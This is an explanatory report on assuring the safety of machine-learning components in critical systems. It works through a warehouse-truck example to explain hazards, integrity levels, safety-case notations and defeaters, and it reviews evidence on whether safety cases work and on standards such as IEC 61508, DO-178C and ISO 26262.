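# Safety assurance for AI in critical infrastructure, transport and medicine, compared with established safety engineering and safety cases

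## What safety assurance is, and what machine learning changes

Safety assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough to use, together with the work that produces that confidence. Aircraft makers, railway signalling engineers, nuclear operators and medical device manufacturers all do this work, and none of them promises zero risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, counts a system as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate. That level depends on the setting. An aircraft carrying paying passengers, for example, has to meet a different limit from the same aircraft in military service.

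Engineers developed most established assurance practices for machinery and for software they wrote line by line to meet stated requirements. A trained model's behaviour comes from parameters that an algorithm fits to data, so several of the usual assurance methods are less effective for it.

### The basic terms

For example, a driverless truck might move pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. Its front camera sends images to a detector, a trained model that classifies each image as containing a person or not, and the truck stops when the model detects one.

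*Harm* is injury to people, such as a crushed foot, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the truck moving towards a person it has not detected. The person may well step aside unhurt. Engineers work with hazards because they can list them and design against them before the first accident. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a rare reactor meltdown and a fairly common car crash can both be serious risks.

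A *safety function* is an action the system must perform to prevent or limit harm. The truck's emergency stop is one, and it works only if the camera, detector, controller and brakes all work. Engineers call the part of safety that depends on such control and protection systems *functional safety*.

*Verification* means checking that the system meets its specification. If the specification requires the truck to stop for any standing adult within six metres, verification tests whether it does. *Validation* means checking that the specification and the system suit the real use. If workers in this warehouse often kneel to pick up fallen boxes, a truck that passes every verification test can still run one of them over.

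The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the truck, these might be indoor aisles, a dry floor, a minimum level of lighting and adults on foot. A wet loading bay at night is outside this domain. Evidence gathered in the aisles doesn't support any claim about the loading bay, so somebody has to keep the truck out of it.

A functional safety assessment applies these ideas in a set order. Engineers identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, choose protective measures and write safety requirements for them. They then design and build the system, verify and validate it, and monitor and maintain it in service. Greater risk requires a more demanding integrity level, a grade that sets how reliable a safety function must be or how rigorously engineers must develop it.

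### Two styles of regulation

Under *prescriptive* regulation, an inspector checks whether the company carried out the activities and met the technical rules listed in the regulations. *Goal-setting* regulation instead requires the company to argue that the risk from its own installation is acceptable, and the regulator judges that argument.

British offshore oil and gas is the standard example of the goal-setting style. In 1988 fire and explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator prepare a safety case and submit it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992, and operating without an accepted safety case is an offence. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (HSE, 2020) describes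 a regime that places responsibility on those who create the risks. Most conditions on a British nuclear site licence also set goals and leave the specifics to the licence holder, according to *LC 14*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) guide for its inspectors.

*Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) uses a dispute over BP's Texas City refinery to show what this changes in practice. In 2009, some years after a disaster at the refinery, the US workplace safety agency proposed a further $87 million in fines. Part of the dispute concerned existing relief valves, which the agency wanted to meet an industry performance standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that existing valves at most US refineries did not meet it either. Hopkins argues that this reply would have been irrelevant under a general duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable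 (ALARP, the British formula), because the court would have asked whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable.

Goal-setting requires someone at the regulator who can tell a good argument from a bad one, which in Hopkins's view means paying much higher salaries than regulators traditionally offer. It also does not prevent box-ticking. ONR rewrote its guidance in June 2026 because it wanted safety cases to become working tools again, "rather than documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process" (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

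The two styles are usually used together. An operator names the technical standards it will follow in its safety case, and the regulator can then enforce them. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to a critic of safety cases, points out that Cullen thought both kinds of rule necessary.

The balance between prescriptive rules and goal-setting matters a good deal for a trained model. A rulebook for conventional software lists activities, such as tracing each piece of code to a requirement, that the developer of a trained model may be unable to carry out meaningfully. A goal-setting regime lets the developer proceed without them, but the developer then has the harder job of finding an argument that a competent regulator will accept.

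### Which sectors use safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Several safety-critical industries rely on safety cases, above all in Britain, but others obtain approval mainly by other means.

| Sector | Explicit safety case? | Main basis for approval |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear sites | Yes | An adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety |
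| UK offshore oil and gas | Yes | A safety case that HSE has accepted |
| UK defence | Yes | A safety case, with reports that summarise it |
| UK rail | Yes for signalling systems; operators now follow another route | For operators, a safety certificate or authorisation resting on a safety management system |
| Airliner software | Not usually | Compliance with standards, chiefly DO-178C, and review of the developer's evidence |
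| Most medical devices | Not usually | Compliance with standards and review of submitted technical and clinical evidence |

Nuclear safety cases rest on a licence condition, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation's main guide on the subject, *Safety cases*, sets out for inspectors. In defence, the Ministry of Defence procedure *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) has project teams gather all their safety information into one case. British rail operators also needed safety cases until 2006, when new regulations replaced these with a safety management system, meaning the organisation's standing arrangements for controlling risk. According to guidance from the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, most operators must now hold a certificate or authorisation showing that the regulator has accepted that system.

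A safety case differs from other forms of assurance in making its argument explicit. A company seeking approval for airliner software also has reasons to think the software safe, but much of the reasoning is in the standard, where a committee decided in advance which activities would be enough. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, the National Academies committee notes, a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Aviation achieved much of this record by means other than safety cases, so the record is limited evidence for using them for AI. But aviation's approach requires a standards committee to know which activities are enough, and little is yet known about that for trained models.

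### How a trained model is made

To build the truck's detector, developers collect many thousands of pictures from warehouses, and people label them by drawing a box around each person. The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

At first the parameters are more or less arbitrary, and so are the network's answers. A training program runs pictures through the network and computes a *loss*, a score that rises when the network misses a person, reports one who is not there, or puts the box in the wrong place. The program changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this a great many times. Developers then measure the error rate on labelled pictures they kept out of training. If the error rate is low enough, they freeze the parameters and install the model in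 the truck.

The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a perfect score on the training pictures would not guarantee a correct result on the next picture from the camera. Statisticians can prove limits on the expected error on new data, but the proofs rest on assumptions that real use breaks, typically that new pictures come from the same mix of situations as the training pictures.

### Four properties that trouble existing standards

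**Incomplete specification.** "Stop for any person within six metres" is a good requirement for a truck. But nobody knows how to write "there is a person in this picture" as a condition on pixel values, so the labelled pictures have to serve as the specification. They are always incomplete because, as the National Academies committee observes, no team can collect an example of every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that a picture between two training pictures should get an answer between theirs. Written requirements also have gaps, as the kneeling worker shows, but a careful reader has some chance of spotting them.

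Training data shapes how a machine learning model behaves. Training lowers the average loss, which favours getting common cases right at the expense of rare ones. It also exploits any pattern that happens to help. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If nearly everyone in the truck's training pictures wears a yellow vest, the detector may in effect be detecting vests, and could miss a visitor in a dark coat. Reviewing the program's code would not reveal this, because no engineer wrote the rule. A change of setting can also cause errors, even when there is nothing wrong with the training pictures. For example, medical imaging models trained at a university hospital often make more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

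**Nobody can trace a network's internal logic to requirements.** In conventional safety software, reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. A network has no line of code for kneeling people. What it computes about them is spread across a mass of parameters, which engineers cannot read to see which cases are missing. Researchers can mathematically prove some properties of small networks, but by the National Academies committee's estimate, their methods at the end of 2024 were still orders of magnitude short of handling perception models of the size in use. Engineers therefore fall back on testing to verify these models.

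**Unpredictable errors on unfamiliar inputs.** A network will produce an answer for any picture, even one unlike anything in its training, and the answer can be bizarre. In a well-known demonstration, an alteration too small for a person to see led an image classifier to label a school bus as an ostrich. Developers can add a *novelty detector*, a component that raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar, but it can fail on unfamiliar inputs too. Networks tend to represent only the features that their training task required, so the detector may miss a new object that differs from the old ones in some other respect. To estimate how often this happens, engineers test with novelties they already know about and assume that future ones will resemble them. The National Academies committee says plainly that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. For the same reason, a truck that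 relies on a trained model to detect when it has left its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is permitted to drive, will sometimes miss that it has done so.

### The gap between two engineering cultures

The same committee, which received funding from Open Philanthropy for its work, gave most weight to the finding that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and that these must be reconciled before trained models can deliver their expected benefits in safety-critical systems.

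The best image classifier the National Academies committee cites is 97.0 percent correct on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare such classifiers. A common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999 percent correct. Taken at face value, the classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher than that baseline.

The comparison is rough because ImageNet accuracy is a share of pictures, while safety engineers usually state the failure rate of a continuously working function per hour. A camera taking ten pictures a second gives the truck's detector 36,000 chances to err in an hour, which widens the gap. Many of those errors do no harm because another picture arrives a tenth of a second later, but this helps less when errors repeat, and a detector that misses a half-hidden worker in one picture is quite likely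 to miss the same worker in the next. So 30 million is a poor measure of the gap for any real machine, though the committee's conclusion that existing machine-learning methods cannot close it alone does not depend on the exact figure.

*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar where committee members described the cultural differences between machine learning and safety engineering. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. If one warehouse picture in a thousand shows a kneeling worker and the detector misses every one, its average accuracy can still be 99.9 percent. Machine-learning researchers would consider that score excellent, but safety engineers would consider the defect disqualifying.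 George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the study, added that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can achieve the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

The National Academies committee found minimal interaction between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, and it criticises both groups, though not equally. It writes that machine-learning researchers "appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks", and that some systems have reached the public without proper assurance as a result. Safety engineers are sceptical of trained models. Many of their standards do not directly consider machine learning, and some forbid particular uses of it.

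It proposes a new engineering discipline that draws on both, with new standards and test methods. One of its findings is that developers must redesign trained components to keep verified levels of accuracy throughout their operational domain. According to the accompanying discussion, however, such components will never be perfect, and the rest of the system has to allow for their mistakes, for instance with radar or lidar sensors that still work when the camera fails. Redesigning the components is a research programme with no delivery date, so an engineer who has to put a truck into a warehouse this year can only work on making the rest of the system tolerate their mistakes.

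## How a safety case is built, and whether safety cases work

The engineer installing a truck still has to convince somebody that the rest of the system tolerates the camera's mistakes well enough. In a safety case, the engineer sets out the reasons and evidence so that a sceptical reader can check each step.

### From Piper Alpha to driverless vehicles

*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The British offshore oil and gas industry adopted them only after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* reports that the public inquiry blamed the first leak on simultaneous maintenance of a pump and related safety equipment.

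Lord Cullen's inquiry lasted two years and produced 106 recommendations, according to *Process safety thirty years after Piper Alpha disaster* in the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Cullen later described the management failings at an anniversary conference, covered in Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*. The platform had no procedure for shift handovers, and people often ignored its permit-to-work system, which is supposed to stop one crew from starting equipment that another has taken apart. An inspector with a list of required valves and alarms could have missed both failings, since neither is a piece of equipment. An operator writing a safety case has to explain how it controls its hazards, including the procedures it uses.

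Safety cases have since spread well beyond British industry. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend them for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste. According to *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (2024), a set of conference slides, American regulators also use them in some areas, including infusion pumps and some drone operations.

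The same slides list UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, chiefly self-driving vehicles, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. A developer who follows it must write a safety case that addresses long lists of topics. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a number of test miles, so developers have to choose their own and justify it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

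A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the truck stops within three metres". *Evidence* is anything the engineers use to support the claim, such as a test report. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *Context* specifies what the words refer to, such as which truck and which warehouse. An *assumption* is something the engineers take to be true without offering evidence.

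Engineers usually draw a safety case's argument as a diagram, most often in one of two notations. In *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), developed at the University of York, claims are called "goals" and appear as rectangles. A "strategy" explains how the engineer splits a goal into smaller goals. The splitting continues until each of the smallest goals is supported by a "solution", a circle that names an item of evidence. Contexts and assumptions appear beside the goals they apply to.

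In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) use GSN to build a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that follows instructions in ordinary language. The top goal in the case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. One context attached to that goal is that SimLingo runs in a driving simulator. A reader who missed this context could think the goal covers real streets.

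The other notation, *claims-arguments-evidence* (CAE), comes from the firm Adelard. It has the same tree shape, but an argument box between a claim and its support states why the support is enough. In GSN, the author may leave out the strategy and draw an arrow directly from one goal to another, which makes it easier to skip the reasoning.

Neither notation prevents a bad argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN gives little guidance on judging whether evidence is good enough, and that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. They think CAE can have the same weaknesses.

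### The argument for the truck

Suppose the truck drives at two metres per second, its camera takes ten pictures a second, and the detector can recognise a person up to six metres ahead. With a full load, the truck needs up to three metres to stop. The detector therefore has three metres of travel, or fifteen pictures, in which to detect somebody standing in the aisle. The safety case might go as follows.

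- **Claim 1.** The risk that the truck runs into a person is acceptably low.
  - *Context:* marked aisles, a dry floor, a minimum level of lighting and adults on foot. The truck's maker and the warehouse operator have agreed a figure for "acceptably low".
  - *Assumption:* nobody steps into the truck's path less than three metres ahead of it.
  - *Argument:* the hazard analysis found three ways for the truck to hit someone. It could fail to stop after detecting a person, fail to detect the person in time, or drive somewhere it is not allowed. Claims 2, 3 and 4 each deal with one of these.
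- **Claim 2.** Once the detector reports a person, the truck stops within three metres.
  - *Evidence:* brake tests with the heaviest permitted load, and verification of the controller's software.
- **Claim 3.** The detector reports people in time often enough to meet the agreed figure.
  - **Claim 3a.** In 2,000 recorded approaches that the developers kept out of training, the detector reported the person in time in all but two. *Evidence:* the test report.
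  - **Claim 3b.** The people and conditions in the recordings match those in the warehouse. *Evidence:* records of whom the developers filmed, where and when.
  - *Argument (the weakest inference in the case):* a detector that works this well on the recordings will work as well in the warehouse.
- **Claim 4.** The truck stays in the marked aisles.
  - *Evidence:* tests of its positioning system and of the barrier at the loading bay.

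Claim 2 also relies on tests to predict what will happen later, but that prediction is fairly safe. Engineers understand how stopping distance grows with load, so a test at the heaviest load covers the lighter ones. They have no similar rule for pictures. Developers can learn very little about detecting a kneeling worker from recordings of a thousand standing ones, and the filming records for Claim 3b list only the situations that somebody thought of filming. More recordings of the same kind would strengthen Claim 3a but not Claim 3b. Fifteen pictures also don't provide fifteen independent chances of detection, since misses tend to repeat from one picture to the next.

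Developers of similar systems have made arguments like this one. Yu and colleagues point to a published safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. SMIRK's developers used AMLAS, a method for assembling safety evidence at each stage of building a trained model.

The truck's maker would gain little by replacing Claim 3 with something easier, such as a year without accidents at another warehouse. The maker would still have to show that people in that warehouse look and behave like people in this one, which is Claim 3b. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019), a study of credible and faulty arguments, mainly for self-driving vehicles, describes this kind of argument, "proven in use", among the common approaches.

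### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A *defeater* is a reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning between them might be wrong. If the same ten workers appear in the training pictures and the test recordings, the test report behind Claim 3a is weaker evidence than it seems. If everybody in the recordings wore a yellow vest, the report may be accurate but provide little evidence about visitors without one. Warehouse workers will also object to the assumption under Claim 1, because people do step out of side aisles.

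*Assurance 2.0*, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from CAE, requires engineers to search systematically for such doubts, called defeaters, and to record each one in the case with their response. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to an argument about the misuse of general-purpose models for cyberattacks, engineers may refute a defeater, mitigate it or accept it as a *residual doubt*, a risk that remains if the system goes into service. The case fails if they can neither remove nor reduce a serious doubt.

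For the side aisles, the engineers could program the truck to slow down at every junction, which shortens its stopping distance. For the vests, they could film people in other clothes and test again, or the operator could turn away anyone without a vest. Turning people away would change the context of Claim 1, and somebody would have to enforce the rule on every shift.

Assurance 2.0 also restricts the kinds of reasoning an argument may use. Chen and colleagues list five permitted steps, all of which the truck's case needs:

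- *Concretion* makes a vague claim specific, as when the engineers replace "the truck is safe" with an agreed figure for collisions.
- *Substitution* exchanges one claim for an equivalent one, for instance moving from the model that the developers tested to an identical copy in the truck.
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, as Claim 1 splits into Claims 2, 3 and 4.
- *Calculation* derives a claim from numbers, such as the fifteen pictures from the speed and the stopping distance.
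- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to a test report or other record.

These restrictions are meant to make the reasoning deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, permits weaker, inductive steps only where absolutely necessary. The finished case should then be *indefeasible*, which Chen and colleagues explain as meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement.

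That standard is hard for a trained model to meet. The inference from the recordings to the warehouse is inductive, and redrafting the argument cannot make it deductive. The engineers can state the uncertainty openly in Claim 3b, where a reviewer can find it more easily, but they cannot list every way a person might look to a camera. Some doubt about Claim 3b will therefore remain, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

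### Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). It was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

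MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the term "Paperwork Culture" for organisations whose staff write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe. It overstates the Nimrod report's findings in saying that the report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave's harshest criticism in that report was of one safety case, and he wanted to keep the practice but rename it "risk cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The accident does show that a worthless safety case can get past everyone whose job is to check it, but we cannot tell from one accident how often that happens, or whether the same organisations would have found the fault under another system.

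Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, which is *confirmation bias*, and that safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Whoever writes the truck's safety case has an incentive to film ordinary shifts and conclude that Claim 3b holds. An engineer told to make the truck hit a dummy would start by testing it with dummies that are kneeling, in dark clothing or half hidden. Leveson also suggests that the regulator picks up the same bias from reading the maker's argument.

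In response to Leveson, Habli and colleagues reject some objections to safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who review civil aircraft designs for the US regulator don't suffer from it too. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message on the list, reports that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that its author has seen no systematic bias.

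These replies are weak evidence against bias. If the two regimes produce similar reviews, safety cases may be no worse than aviation's approach, but reviewers could be equally biased under both. The mailing-list author is also reporting personal experience, and people don't reliably notice bias in themselves or their colleagues.

A more practical response is to build the search for faults into the method, as Assurance 2.0 does with its defeaters. I expect this to help most when the person looking for defeaters has nothing to lose by finding one.

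A safety case's author may list only the doubts they have already answered. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

### Evidence that safety cases work

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) comes closest to measuring the effect of safety cases on safety. It used the risk figures from thirteen offshore safety cases to compare risk before and after the operators' planned improvements. Expected deaths across the thirteen installations fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19.

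This reduction was a prediction that the operators and their contractors had calculated themselves in the documents being evaluated. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. HSE acknowledged that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. Of 21 companies in an accompanying survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Among offshore workers, 72 percent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks, though almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE.

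HSE's records of its own reviews are more persuasive. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might have prevented acceptance. Operators' responses included installing new equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes. So competent reviewers found real faults by reading safety cases, and operators fixed them. We can't tell from the records whether the same assessors would have found as many faults by another method. The regime had cost the industry roughly £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

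NASA sponsored two broader reviews of *assurance cases*, the general term for safety cases and similar arguments about other properties, such as security. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, described twelve examples from different fields and surveyed the ways of evaluating such cases. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), the same three authors used case studies and interviews with experts to examine seven claims that supporters make. Winstead (2025), in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*, summarises their verdicts:

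| Claim about assurance cases | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded, on the historical record and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easy to substantiate |
| They allocate responsibility better | Appears well backed |
| They organise information better | True with caveats, since the rigour can make them hard to follow |
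| They meet modern certification challenges | Largely well supported, especially for complex or novel systems |
| They are an efficient route to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They offer a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

The verdicts are mostly favourable, but none of the seven claims is that fewer people get hurt when safety cases are used. The first comes closest, but it is hard to disprove because a supporter can always say that a safety case that failed was used where it was unsuitable. Habli and colleagues add that the findings rest entirely on published literature and practitioners' accounts of their own work, and that the literature contains very little systematic testing. They consider the evidence for the value of safety cases poor overall.

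The lack of proof that safety cases work is not a reason to prefer prescriptive standards, which are also unproven. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, even though aviation software has a good safety record. Evidence is scarce because serious accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and nobody will pay to develop the same aircraft twice under different rules.

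Habli and colleagues propose a study comparing the methods in real projects, but nobody has run it yet. One of their hypotheses, which is relevant to the truck, is that a more rigorous argument might make very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but lead to fewer safety incidents for an aircraft that taxis itself. This seems plausible, because engineers already know which activities produce good braking software.

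### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a long safety case might want a single figure for how far to trust it, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which link the probabilities of related statements. Six use Dempster–Shafer or related theories, which let an analyst assign some weight to "don't know". The last uses a weighted average.

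Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published example for each of twelve techniques, then altered the example to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that didn't suit the test.

One of the Dempster–Shafer techniques gave a safety argument covering 21 hazards a sufficiency score of 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard very bad, scoring it 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency. The overall score fell only to 0.765, so the good evidence for the other twenty hazards almost hid the bad evidence for this one. When they kept the bad evidence but counted nineteen of the other hazards as one, the score dropped to 0.079, even though the system and its behaviour had not changed.

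Another technique produced about 90 percent confidence in safety when the analyst was 99.9 percent confident that the list of hazards was complete, and still produced 86 percent when the analyst's confidence in the list was 0.1 percent. A third relied on a questionnaire. One question was whether there was information on the competence of the people who compiled the hazard log, so information showing that they were incompetent would also count as a yes.

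For the truck, a calculation of this kind could let excellent brake test results make up for recordings that look nothing like the warehouse, even though Claim 1 needs Claims 2, 3 and 4 all to hold.

Graydon and Holloway do not conclude that the underlying probability theories are wrong or that no technique could work. A method that fails on awkward examples might still be right most of the time, but its proposers have to show that it is. The supporting evidence was thin, consisting of one experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts get similar scores for the same argument, and whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents. Eight years later, when Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed practitioners about how they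 assess confidence, they noted that little was known about which methods people use.

Without a trustworthy number, reviewers have to judge each doubt individually. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the usual approach as qualitative, with engineers working on the defeaters until they judge that none remains a significant source of doubt. For Claim 3b, that means asking who was in the recordings, who was missing and how the truck would respond to those missing people. Assurance 2.0 provides no general threshold for when the answers are good enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* says practitioners have to set one for each system, based on the risk of putting it into service.

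## How risk decides the evidence required

Standards in established industries contain a procedure for rating each hazard, and the rating determines the integrity level of the safety function that guards against that hazard. Engineers therefore rarely have to set their own threshold.

### From a hazard to a level

Hazard analysis starts from what the system is supposed to do. Engineers take each function and ask what would happen if it stopped working, acted at the wrong time or gave a wrong result. The truck's stopping function can fail in two main ways. The truck might not stop for a person, or it might brake hard for no reason and throw its load into the aisle. Engineers rate these two failures separately.

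Most schemes rate risk by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could still avoid harm once something has gone wrong. *Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2026), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for machine control systems, adds the likelihood of the hazardous event. Engineers rate the risk as if the safety function didn't exist, to determine how much the function must reduce it.

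The IEC's draft *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) uses "necessary risk reduction" to mean the reduction needed to bring a risk down to a tolerable level. Engineers take that level from the law, regulators' guidance, industry standards and agreement among the parties. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once every ten years without protection, and the company will tolerate one overflow every 5,000 years. A shut-off valve then has to make overflows 500 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed.

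The draft is part of the third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, on which many industries base their own standards. The 2010 edition is still in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists its replacement as expected in early 2027. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with two scales.

| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Functions needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
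|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shut-off valve, at one failure in 500, falls under SIL 2. The two columns use different units, so readers cannot compare figures between them. Developers may not claim anything better than the bottom row for a single safety system, because the IEC considers those figures the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

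### Aircraft, cars and medical software

Aviation sets the assurance level from severity alone. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for large aircraft, sorts *failure conditions*, such as a loss of all flight displays, by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Each class has a probability limit and a *development assurance level*, from A to E, which determines how many objectives the software's developer must meet under DO-178C, the airliner software standard.

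| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
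| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic conditions began with accident records. JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*, an older piece of European guidance, started from about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these due to aircraft systems. That gave a goal of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that regulators then assumed a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the goal equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

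Under FAA guidance, meeting the number is only part of the evidence, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The number also applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, not to its software, since DO-178C assigns no failure rate to any software level. The National Academies committee's baseline of 10⁻⁹ is demanding for an image classifier, because nobody in aviation has to demonstrate that figure for conventional software alone.

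For road vehicles, ISO 26262 scores severity from 0 to 3, exposure from 0 to 4 and *controllability* from 0 to 3. Controllability is the chance that the driver or somebody nearby can prevent the harm, and a high score means a low chance. If no score is zero, engineers can add them up. A total of 10 gives *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. A complete loss of braking at motorway speed would typically score 3, 4 and 3, which makes it ASIL D.

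ISO 26262 also gives target rates for random hardware failures: below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C. It gives no target for ASIL A. In a car without a driver, engineers have much less reason to give a favourable controllability score, so the same fault can receive a higher ASIL.

Medical software classes don't specify failure rates. Under the 2015 version of IEC 62304, software is in class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, class B if the injury would not be serious, and class A if a failure could not create an unacceptable risk. When choosing the class, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail. The class determines which development activities they must carry out and record, but it doesn't limit how often a class C program may miss a tumour. The EU's high-risk category for AI doesn't specify a failure rate either.

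### Random and systematic failure

A *random hardware failure* happens when a physical part breaks or wears out. Engineers can't predict which relay will stick next, but they can estimate how often relays stick from records of many relays. If a function needs all of several parts to work, its failure rate is the sum of theirs. If either of two independent parts is enough, the chance that both fail when needed is the product of their separate chances.

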